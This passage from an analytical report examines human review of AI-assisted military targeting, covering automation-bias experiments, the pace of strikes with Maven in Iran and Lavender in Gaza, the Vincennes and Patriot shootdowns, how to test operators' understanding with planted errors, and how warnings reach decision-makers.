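| Access to the model | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
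| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

Twenty extra minutes helped people who started on their own far more than people who had the model from the start. With the extra time, those with constant access included an average of only 0.07 more arguments that the model had not given them, compared with 2.1 more among people without the model. With 30 minutes, they correctly judged the trustworthiness of only 34% of the documents, compared with 44% for people without the model. This is worrying for an intelligence staff, because judging sources is a large part of its work.

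The participants who worked alone for 20 minutes and then consulted the model did best overall. They made about as many valid arguments as people without the model, and their essays were less one-sided. This suggests that an officer should study the picture before seeing the label. But when participants had only ten minutes, those who worked in this order wrote the worst essays, and 38% of them said they couldn't use the model effectively in the time left. A planning team should therefore form an independent view first, but this may be bad advice for a crew with little time.

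High stakes don't guarantee that people will use extra time well either. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), 52 people recruited online diagnosed an invented disease in 40 pictures of block-like creatures, first alone and then with an AI model that was wrong about 12 of them. For one group, the disease was mild and a £1.50 bonus depended on accuracy. For the other, the disease was life-threatening and keeping a £4.50 bonus required higher accuracy.

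The high-stakes group took longer over each picture when they had the model, but they were no more accurate and followed its wrong advice more often. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were much more likely to keep a right answer when the model contradicted it, and also more likely to keep a wrong one. Johnson says the high-stakes group deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated. That differs slightly from the paper's estimates, which suggest that the time taken made almost no difference to whether people in this group kept a right answer.

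Participants chose how long to take, and probably spent longer on pictures they found difficult, so the experiment can't show what would have happened if someone had made them wait. But extra time gave them no new information, only longer with the same picture and advice. An officer who spends ten extra minutes looking at a blurred vehicle also gains no new information, but could learn something new by using that time to get a report from a scout.

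### The pace of Maven

The most prominent example of fast targeting is the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. It relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven combines radar signals, drone and satellite pictures and intercepted communications, proposes targets, and suggests which unit should attack them and with what. After a strike, Maven can use damage reports to produce a new list of targets within minutes.

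US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS, a Washington think tank, says in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that this was ten times what was possible before Maven. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck after 38 days, or about 340 a day, which fits the 300 to 500 a day that Al-Monitor (2026) reports for the period after the first three weeks. By comparison, Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an American official who said that Maven had supported more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, and that people had double-checked its recommendations.

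These figures alone don't show that reviewers were in a hurry. Even if all 1,000 of the first day's targets had needed a 45-minute check that day, 75 reviewers could have done the work, and the US military could surely find that many. It may also have checked many fixed sites long before the war. To judge whether the reviews were adequate, an outsider would need to know how many reviewers there were, how long they took and how many proposals they rejected.

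The available clues suggest that operators had little time to review targets. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this time "exceedingly small" but gives no figure in minutes. An opinion piece from the Kurdish outlet Rudaw repeats a claim by Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, that preparing 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 analysts six months, whereas in 2026 one person did the equivalent in two weeks. If that person worked ten hours a day without a day off, each target got about eight minutes. Sankar was describing a product his company sells, and his claim leaves open whether other people checked the targets afterwards. The same article mentions a capacity of 5,000 targets a day. Checking that many at 45 minutes each would take 375 reviewers working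 ten hours a day.

The more often Maven is wrong, the more its outputs need checking. Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, reports that in US military tests as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with about 84% for human analysts. The software has probably improved since then. If it has not, a reviewer with only enough time to agree with Maven would get worse results than an analyst working alone.

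### Seconds per name in Gaza

Israel had reached a similar pace in Gaza in 2023. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) reports that two days into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets. If this account is right, approval limited the pace of the strikes, and the political leadership wanted that limit removed. After 35 days the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day.

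Lavender, which rated Gaza's residents, was reportedly one of the systems that supplied targets. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published in the Israeli magazine *+972*, reported that the army had marked tens of thousands of people as suspects with little human oversight. Ben Daniel, writing in the same magazine, says people could approve targets "in seconds". That would have been enough time for the reported check of whether the person was a man. Even at a minute per name, one reviewer could approve 600 names in a ten-hour day.

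Israel's army rejects this account. In September 2026 it dismissed the testimony of 24 military and intelligence whistleblowers in the documentary *NAZA*, according to CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026). A few days later, The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reported that trained air force and legal officers take part in targeting decisions, and that the air force had sometimes steered missiles away after firing because civilians appeared near the target.

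Both accounts could be partly true. A highly trained officer can approve a name in seconds, and an air force can call off some strikes while approving others with hardly any review. Ben Daniel's article is openly hostile to the war, while the Jerusalem Post's article relies largely on what the army told it. Both the whistleblowers and the army's sources are mostly anonymous. Records of how long each review took and how many names the reviewers rejected would resolve much of the disagreement.

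### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

Long before their systems used machine learning, crews had too little time to understand them. On 3 July 1988, the US warship Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The crew mistook the airliner for a fighter descending to attack them and fired on it about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board.

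Accounts differ on how the crew went wrong. Some say they misread the ship's numerical altitude display, which correctly showed the airliner climbing, while others say they overruled a correct output because they expected an attack. O'Connor writes that later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel, which fits either account.

The disagreement matters because the two explanations call for different remedies. An arrow pointing up or down could have helped people who misread the numbers, but it would have done much less for people who saw that the aircraft was climbing and didn't believe it. For the captain, misreading seems the better explanation, because his crew was telling him that the aircraft was descending and he could hardly have overruled a reading he never received. But the crew's expectations may well have affected how they read the numbers, so the two explanations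 overlap.

Seven minutes would be a long time for a reviewer with nothing else to do, but the captain had to decide in the middle of a gunfight. Flight 655 was a scheduled service, so the crew could have done some of the checking earlier by marking the day's airliners before any of them took off. But the flight left nearly half an hour late, so they would also have needed up-to-date information from air traffic control.

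### Slowing down

The ICRC wants users to have time to deliberate. Dorsey warns that software can produce such long lists of targets that people under time pressure skip the steps for verifying them. She asks for training and for safeguards that leave the assessment of civilian harm to human judgement, though she doesn't explicitly call for slower targeting. But a safeguard that takes half an hour per target will slow an army down unless the army adds staff.

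The experiments support this position only in part. People who already had the machine's answer often gained little from extra time. A rule that every reviewer must wait ten minutes before clicking "approve" would probably achieve very little. A better rule would require particular actions, such as writing down a first judgement before seeing the label or getting a report from a second source.

Slowing down also has military disadvantages. American commanders value Maven's speed because it lets them strike again before Iran can rebuild what it has lost. A mobile rocket launcher may have moved, or fired, by the time a reviewer has finished. Delay matters much less for a warehouse, which will still be there tomorrow.

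A crew with seconds to act can feasibly do very little to verify a target. A headquarters whose own software produces targets faster than its staff can check them has a weaker excuse, because it could strike fewer targets or find more reviewers. If a shortage of time that an army created itself made checks infeasible, the army could reduce its legal duties by buying faster software, which can't be the rule's purpose. An army that claims the enemy left it no time would have to show this for the particular target.

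### Deciding in advance

An attacker who chooses when a war begins can do much of the checking beforehand. Checking 13,000 targets at 45 minutes each would take 9,750 hours, or about seven weeks for the 20 reviewers. The army may have good reasons to carry out many strikes at once in a surprise attack on the first day, since the enemy's aircraft and radars will soon move, but it can still check the fixed targets in the preceding months.

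Planners can also restrict an autonomous weapon to attacking warships in a stretch of sea without civilian traffic, or rule out bombing houses in districts like the one in Mosul. The operator then has fewer questions to answer under pressure.

Advance checks go out of date, however, as reportedly happened with the strike on the school in Minab on the first day of the war. Someone therefore has to check again shortly before each strike whether anything has changed. If this took two minutes per target, the 20 reviewers could recheck 1,000 targets in under two hours, but they would need recent information, and not only from satellites.

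Preparation also helps less as a war goes on. According to O'Connor, the American commander in the region reportedly told Washington in July 2026 that his list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. His staff had to check any target they found after that at wartime speed. Most individual fighters also have to be checked at that speed, because nobody can verify their names and whereabouts months ahead. Planners can decide in advance how much evidence a strike on such targets requires and who has to approve it, but they can't gather the evidence in advance.

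### When delay costs lives

Sometimes there isn't time to understand a machine's output before acting on it. A missile that flies at 300 metres per second and appears on a ship's radar 15 kilometres away will arrive in 50 seconds. If the crew spend a minute checking whether the radar is right, they may die. No reasonable rule could require them to wait, and software that helps them recognise the missile a few seconds sooner may save everyone on board.

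Fast warnings can also save lives. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by an American air force officer, cites a general who says AI has cut the time a threat warning takes to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot who turns away because of a false warning loses some fuel and perhaps the mission, so it makes sense to pass the warning on before anyone has confirmed it.

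These examples don't justify the same speed in attack. A false alarm that makes a pilot turn away does little harm, but the same false alarm on a target list can kill a family. It is also unclear whether faster strikes protect civilians in other ways, such as through better information or a shorter war. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early American experiments with military AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm. The war in Iran was still going on nine months after the first thousand strikes, and Feldstein says that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Slower strikes might have produced a worse result, but there is no way to test this.

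Hostage rescues are a harder case, because rescuers may have no time and be surrounded by civilians. In June 2024, during an Israeli operation in Gaza to free Noa Argamani and other hostages, a rescue vehicle got stuck, and the army had minutes to protect the people in it. The Jerusalem Post reports that the army acknowledges more mistakes can happen in such an operation, because people have less time to understand what is happening around them. Gaza's health ministry counted more than 270 dead. Once the vehicle was stuck, the army probably couldn't check each target carefully. The planners had been in a better position to ask what they would do if a vehicle broke down in a crowded district, and how many bystanders might die if they had to fight their way out.

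Air defence crews also depend on decisions others made earlier. Commanders can reasonably let a crew on the open sea, far from any air route, fire within seconds at anything that behaves like a missile, but the same permission next to a working airport puts every departing airliner at risk. Iran's commanders could have closed their airspace on the night in January 2020 when they expected an American attack, and their crew near Tehran would have had no airliner to mistake for a missile.

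## Training operators and testing whether they understand

Military policies rely heavily on training to give people the knowledge they need, so an army has to find out whether its training works. "Understanding" a system can mean several abilities that don't always go together. An officer may be able to explain that the software often mistakes tractors for armoured cars, but may not be able to pick out which of ten new pictures the software will get wrong. The officer also may not hold fire when a wrong label appears during a busy exercise, with a battery waiting for orders. Holding fire is the only one of these abilities that protects the farmer on the tractor, but it is also the most expensive to test, so armies may be tempted to test what officers can explain and assume the rest.

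### Asking operators what they know

The easiest test to run is a questionnaire. Some questionnaires ask people to rate their own understanding, but *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, notes that people's perceived understanding of a model often doesn't match their actual understanding. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, saw the same problem in weapons tests. He writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that operators new to a system's functions often "don't know what they don't know". For example, an officer who has never heard that snow confuses a detector has no reason to rate their own understanding as low.

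A quiz with right and wrong answers is better. Questions can cover the seasons in which the developers tested the detector, or the share of its alerts that were right. But people can memorise the answers, and someone who knows a fact in the classroom may not think of it at the screen. The air defence crews who shot down airliners over Ukraine and Iran could probably have said in a quiz whether their equipment received air traffic control data.

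### Predicting what the machine will do

In a prediction task, people see new inputs and predict the machine's output. A high score can be misleading if the machine is usually right. Suppose a detector labels 90 of 100 vehicles correctly. An officer who predicts that it will get every vehicle right scores 90% without foreseeing any errors. Testers therefore need to score the officer's predictions for the ten mislabeled vehicles separately and count how often the officer expected an error that didn't happen.

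People can also predict correctly for the wrong reasons. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would sort line graphs into two classes. Highlighting on each graph showed which part the AI had supposedly used. For one group the highlighting was fully correct, and for the others it overlapped with the true region by 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback.

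Participants shown highlighting with 70% or 55% overlap predicted less accurately than those shown fully correct highlighting, while the result for 85% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what the AI had used. Participants' ratings of their own understanding were related to their accuracy only in the group with fully correct explanations. In practice, users rarely know whether an explanation is correct, so they can't tell whether to trust their own sense of understanding.

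*Micro-entries* (2020) suggests asking people to explain their predictions and say how confident they are. This could reveal an officer who correctly expects errors near farms but thinks the cause is mud on the camera. That officer would not expect an error when a tractor appeared on a clean road. People can also pass short tests by luck. Someone who guesses on 20 questions with two possible answers each has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right, so about four of every 200 people who guess will seem to understand the system.

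It may be impossible to train people to predict some systems well. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes experiments in which people became worse at predicting a model's failures as the data and the model grew more complicated. The UK government's defence concept note *How do human machine teamed decision makers make decisions* (2024) warns that people may be unable to predict a system's outputs even with access to its source code. If experienced operators still can't predict a system's errors after good training, the army should perhaps use it only where someone can check each output against another source.

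### Exercises with planted errors

An exercise with planted errors most closely resembles the real decision. Trainers mix wrong outputs with correct ones and count how many of the wrong ones the operator acts on. The exercise has to include plenty of correct outputs, because an operator who rejects everything would catch every error without being useful.

Suppose an officer catches all 30 planted errors. If the officer's true miss rate is m, the chance of catching n errors in a row is

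(1 − m)^n

With a miss rate of 10%, the chance of catching all 30 is 0.9^30, or about 4%. A perfect score therefore rules out miss rates above roughly 10% with 95% confidence, but does not rule out 8% or 9%. More errors give a tighter limit:

| Planted errors | Missed | Upper limit for the true miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

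If a headquarters receives 100 wrong outputs a day, nine get through at a miss rate of 9% and one at a miss rate of 1%. But a test that can show the lower rate takes a long time. If the test has to include 300 errors and one output in 20 is wrong, an officer has to judge 6,000 outputs, which takes 100 hours at a minute each.

An army could test ten officers on 30 errors each. If they catch all 300, their average miss rate is probably below 1%, but any one of them could still be much worse. The army could also make half the outputs wrong, which would cut the time needed to test one officer on 300 errors to ten hours. But people who meet an error every other minute will expect errors and look for them, whereas real duty can be mostly uneventful. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a general describes the air defence crew's problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute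 of panic".

Trainers could plant errors during ordinary duty, as airports do when they insert pictures of fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage. With a targeting system, they would have to make sure that nobody could fire at a planted target.

The arithmetic also holds only if the planted errors resemble real ones. If all 300 are tractors labelled as armoured cars, a perfect score is weak evidence that the officer would notice a wrong position or an out-of-date building label. Trainers can only plant errors that somebody has thought of, but they can at least avoid announcing them. After two friendly-fire accidents in Iraq, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended exercises with "unbriefed surprises".

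### Stopping the simulation to ask questions

Trainers can also stop a simulation without warning, hide the displays and ask people what is going on. The best-known version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). It tests whether people have noticed the relevant facts, understand what they mean, and can predict what will happen next. Trainers could ask the officer how many vehicles are north of the river, which label is based on a picture taken yesterday, and where the convoy will be in five minutes.

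In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, the researchers stopped a flight simulator six times and asked 38 questions in all. Participants had to turn away from the displays to write their answers. The method also works for larger groups. In an army command exercise described in *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations*, a questionnaire appeared on every staff member's screen twice a day, and the exercise resumed when they had answered.

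*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examines 14 reviews covering at least 477 studies and 38 ways to measure people's awareness of a situation. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) had the most evidence that it measures what it should, and the paper recommends it as current best practice, although it can be awkward to use. Evidence for most of the other methods was limited.

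Test results depend on the questions the trainer asks. Suppose the screen shows three enemy vehicles, but one is really a tractor. An officer who remembers the display may get full marks if the trainer asks only what it showed. To test whether the officer understands the machine, the trainer has to ask what is really there, or which label is most likely to be wrong. Questions can also alert officers to problems they might otherwise have missed. An officer who has been asked how old the pictures are will probably check their age for the rest of the exercise.

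### The aircraft identification experiment

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on how people use military AI advice. In 2022 Michael Horowitz, who had earlier listed training as a component of meaningful human control, and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. They tested how people act by asking them to decide, from features such as the shape of the wings and tail, whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy.

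After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, each person judged ten aircraft with some features partly or wholly hidden. They had 10 seconds in some rounds and 7 in others. In most rounds they then received advice, which they were told came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions said this adviser either had undergone "extensive testing and training" for the task or was still being tested and trained. Chance determined whether the advice was right. Participants could then change their answer, except in a comparison condition without advice.

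Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed 23% of their answers. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to feel confident but not enough to see its limits. The results fitted this expectation, as people with the least AI background had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. People also changed their answers somewhat more often when they were told the adviser was well tested, but this made less difference to those who generally distrusted AI.

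Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always automation bias. The fall to 16% shows that people with more AI background followed the AI less often, but we can't tell whether this was an improvement without information about accuracy. Horowitz and Kahn provide some of this information, reporting that among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background were better at accepting corrections and rejecting bad advice.

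"AI background" is also a loose measure of knowledge. It combined a two-question quiz with questions about what people had heard of and used, and the quiz counted for only a fifth of the score. Only 25 people got both quiz questions fully right. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 overall on a scale from 0 to 1, so the estimate for the top of the scale is based on relatively few people.

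### The West Point cadets

In May 2025 a similar experiment took place at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the 2022 sample aged 25 or under who had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. They counted following wrong advice as automation bias and failing to follow right advice as algorithm aversion.

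| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Answers changed after advice | 23% | 14% |
| Changed, adviser well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed, adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Automation bias | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Algorithm aversion | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The figures for well-tested and partly tested advisers seem to be shares of all rounds with advice, since they add up to roughly the overall rate. Either way, the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often with the supposedly well-tested adviser as with the partly tested one, while the young people in the public sample hardly distinguished between the two.

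This is how a sensible officer would treat a real system if the claim about testing were true. In the experiment, the claim was no guide to whether the advice was right, because that was decided separately at random. A supplier's assurance that a detector has had "extensive testing" could mislead the cadets just as easily if the tests took place in a different climate.

The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is the most encouraging result. The rates of 9.0% for the public and 3.9% for the cadets appear to be shares of all the easier AI rounds, including those where the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and performance in practice, they estimated rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. The cadets made only 20 such errors, so their rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 12%.

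The measure of algorithm aversion is too crude to support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that whatever made the cadets less prone to automation bias did not make them more willing to accept correct advice. They base this on similar rates of aversion, but the number of rounds used to calculate those rates equals the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The rates therefore apparently include people whose first answer was right and who kept it when the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues themselves point out that the measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

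There are also reasons to doubt that training explains the difference between the groups:

- The cadets were volunteers. Of the 529 invited, fewer than half took part, for bonus points worth 0.1% of a course.
- The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when far more people had used AI. The public sample also came from nine countries.
- The public could barely do the task. With two possible answers, 52% is about what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to their answer.
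- Everyone at West Point receives military training, so there was no group of untrained cadets to compare them with. People who choose a military academy may differ from others before they arrive.

The cadets did know more about AI. About 14% answered both quiz questions correctly, compared with 0.3% of the original public sample. But AI background did not predict who would follow wrong advice once the statistical model accounted for which group people belonged to. If lessons about AI made the difference, one might expect it to. Something else at West Point could have helped, such as practice making decisions under pressure, or the cadets may have been better at recognising aircraft.

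A stronger experiment would give AI training to a random half of a cadet class and test everyone several months later. It should use a harder task than comparing an aircraft with a guide. It should also test whether people notice when a system fails to report something, such as a missile, because the cadet experiment only covered wrong advice.

### The Patriot shootdowns

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews who had passed their training shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. The crews were using Patriot, an air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and guides missiles to them. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley, the two aircraft were among 11 targets that American Patriot units engaged during the main fighting. The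 other nine were ballistic missiles.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began to descend, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, and the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an identification request and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

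The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes the Patriot crew as "fully trained". But their training concentrated on general types of threat rather than on the threats Iraq posed or on recognising false alarms. It also taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The inquiry thought they had about a minute to decide, while Hawley says they had less than ten seconds.

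After this accident, commanders kept the launchers on standby to allow a second look before firing. In Hawley's account, the computer then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, apparently because of electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher would fire once it was ready. The Patriot missile flew to where the target should have been, searched for it and hit the F/A-18, killing the pilot.

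Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what would follow from it. A quiz beforehand could have exposed ignorance, but only a realistic exercise was likely to show that someone might forget under pressure. The officer also wasn't at the controls, so an army that tests only the operators would miss errors like this.

Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information was not included in the crews' training. The Army's own inquiry criticised training based on "rote drills". Crews qualified for duty by carrying out set procedures correctly, which is a good test of whether they can operate the equipment when it works but doesn't show whether they can tell when it is wrong. Hawley adds that the Army became complacent after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, and then reduced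 the training and experience of its crews.

Better training might not have saved the Tornado. The British inquiry found that the aircraft's identification equipment had a fault the aircrew didn't know about. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification method, and much of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were far too broad. With a clear picture of the airspace, the battery's crew would have had a much better chance of recognising a friendly aircraft.

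The crews also had reason to trust the system. Nine of the 11 targets were real missiles, and a crew that hesitated over one could have died. But the crews had learned to trust the computer in general, although they needed to know which of its classifications to doubt.

In 1992 Hawley had warned the Army about relying on the automatic mode, so he has some stake in blaming training and automation. But the British inquiry independently supports much of his account. Friendly fire of this kind continues. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 on 4 December 2026, and that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March. The F-16 investigation is still under way, and it is too early to say whether training played any part.

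### How long training lasts

There is little direct evidence about how long operators remember a system's limitations. The experiment with the cadets tested them only once, and the 20 practice graphs in Baer's experiment came immediately before the test.

The Patriot record suggests that lessons are forgotten or never learned. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing on lessons from friendly-fire incidents named some "atrophied" air defence skills as a problem, though the Army was still withholding details of what caused the Patriot accidents. Soldiers get out of practice when the machine does most of the work, and may then be slow to notice a problem and take over.

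In 2005 and 2006, a unit trained for a major test of new Patriot software meant to correct the faults exposed in Iraq. The unit completed the planned training, but individuals and crews did not reach the required standard. During the test, they again shot at simulated friendly aircraft far too often. Hawley's team had already pointed out many of the weaknesses in the training.

By 2017 the Army had added situations like those of 2003 to its courses and was teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley considered this an improvement, but courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. In tests, crews continued to make similar mistakes, especially when events did not follow the script. This is Hawley's professional observation, not a published error rate, but it suggests that crews learned how to handle the cases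 they had practised better than they understood the underlying problem.

Simulators can give crews more practice. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop course that the Army developed to familiarise less experienced crews with complex situations. Hawley cautions that extreme situations, in which a skilled person is most needed, are also the hardest to simulate.

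Knowledge of a system's errors can mislead an operator after the software changes. Suppose an update stops a detector from mistaking tractors for armoured cars but makes it worse with buses. An officer who learned the old errors will reject correct warnings near farms and trust wrong ones in towns. A certificate should therefore name the software version, and the army should test people again after any update that changes the pattern of errors.

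### Certifying people and machines together

Testing the software and the crew separately can also give the wrong answer about how well they perform together. Suppose a detector is wrong about 100 of every 1,000 vehicles, and its operators miss 10% of these errors, so they act on ten wrong labels. A new version is wrong about only 50. But the operators now see errors so rarely that they stop looking carefully and miss 30% of them, so they act on 15 wrong labels even though the software has improved. This is a realistic worry, because a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

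Only testing the crew on the actual software would reveal this. NATO researchers have spent several years studying how to build human control into each stage of a system's life. GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* reports that on 14 January 2026 NATO's science organisation released a study by one of its research groups on the balance between human decisions and increasingly autonomous systems. Neither the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 nor the British principles specify how many of a machine's errors a crew has to catch.

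Hawley's proposals are closer to a working method. He wants armies to treat the soldiers' performance as part of the weapon's performance, to let crews build trust through experience of where the system fails, and to train them on difficult cases over a long period. He also wants designers to try out early versions with expert operators. Otherwise they may not learn from testing that a system demands more than its crews can manage until it is too late to do much about it.

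A joint test is of little use if the army can fail it and still field the system. The Army's evaluators concluded that the new Patriot software required more of operators than the existing training standard provided, but Hawley writes that the request to release it to units took little account of the problems with training and human performance.

There seems to be no agreed pass mark for operators' understanding. The Political Declaration doesn't define "sufficient" understanding. After more than 35 years of work on air defence, Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise a nearly autonomous weapon. He adds that American rules have long required "positive human control" over such systems without clearly defining it, and that in practice this could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the controls.

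A single pass mark for all systems would make little sense, because missing one error in ten may be acceptable when the result is a wasted drone flight but not when it is a strike near houses. An army could instead set a pass mark for each use before the test begins. It would have to decide how many wrong outputs operators may act on, how many right ones they may reject, and how many planted errors to include in the test. To show a miss rate below 1%, it would need about 300 planted errors if the crew catches every one, and about 475 if the crew misses one.

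## Getting warnings to the person who decides, and keeping a record

Even a well-trained officer can only use the information that reaches the command post, and most of it comes from other people. The developers know what data they used, and the testers know that the detector confuses tractors with armoured cars. An analyst who has studied the valley knows that farmers are harvesting this week. A lawyer knows which facts the law depends on, and the commander knows what the strike is meant to achieve. No one person could learn all of this, so an army has to decide who needs to know what and how they will find out.

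### Who has to know what

| Person | Knows best | Has to pass on | Usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training data, and what changed in the latest version | Conditions the system was not built for | A model card, and a notice with each update |
| Tester | Error rates for each type of object and setting | The errors that could cost lives | A test report, and a warning on the screen |
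| Analyst | The place and the people in it | When somebody last observed the site, and how | An entry in the target's file |
| Lawyer | The rule | Which facts are still missing | Advice on the particular strike |
| Commander | The purpose, and how long the strike can wait | What decision the output will serve | Orders, and questions to the staff |

The commander only needs to know that the software misidentifies tractors, whether any are nearby, and whom to ask if in doubt, not how the developers labelled each tractor.

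The commander also has to pass information to the others. An analyst who lists a building as a barracks for a general survey of the region may reasonably rely on an old observation. Before an air strike, the analyst would want a new one, but has to know that somebody is planning a strike. Testers who have found 20 weaknesses likewise can't tell which matter until they know what the army will use the system for.

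Warnings often get lost before they reach the person who decides. If five people in turn have to pass a warning on, and each remembers to nine times in ten, it will arrive about 59% of the time (0.9^5). Warnings can also lose detail when they are summarised. "Mistakes tractors for armoured cars in open fields" may become "some false alarms" in a summary, and "tested" in a summary of that summary. Secrecy rules may also stop an analyst from telling the officer why a source is doubtful.

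An army can avoid some of these losses by attaching the warning to the target's file, so that everyone who opens the file sees it. This works only if every program used to plan a strike reads that file and displays the warning.

### When software merges the steps

In traditional targeting, one person identifies the object, another picks the weapon, a third estimates the harm to civilians and a lawyer reviews the plan. This is slow, but at each handover someone has to state a result that the next person can question. If one system does most of these steps, the specialists may never see the part they could have corrected.

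According to Klare, the American targeting system Maven covers several steps, from merging sources to planning the direction of an attack. An official in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* says that, earlier in the process, specialised analysts enter a building in a database as a possible target, often years in advance and with several layers of oversight. The entry might not be reviewed again until someone considers a strike. Planners can then use Maven to generate target lists from the database, including with AI tools such as Anthropic's language model Claude, and reorder them by distance or by the probability of destroying the target.

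Distance and the probability of destruction are unrelated to whether the building is still a military one. A recommendation might combine an aircraft's position from a minute ago, a weather report from this morning and a building label from 2013. If the screen shows only when the software produced the recommendation, all of that information will look up to date. A designer could instead show the date of the recommendation's oldest input.

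A single choice between "approve" and "reject" also gives the officer no way to express a partial doubt. An officer who accepts everything in the plan except the identification has to reject all of it or approve it despite the doubt, and under pressure many would probably approve it. Separate approvals for the identification, the location, the weapon and the expected harm would be slower, but each could go to somebody qualified to give it.

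Software can merge information and still keep a date or a warning attached through a hundred steps, which five people passing it along can't do reliably. But designers have to provide a place for the warning at every step.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported that the school was on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy and had once been part of their base.

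The school and the base shared a compound in 2013, but satellite pictures showed that this later changed. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Anyone who compared the pictures could have noticed the change about ten years before the strike.

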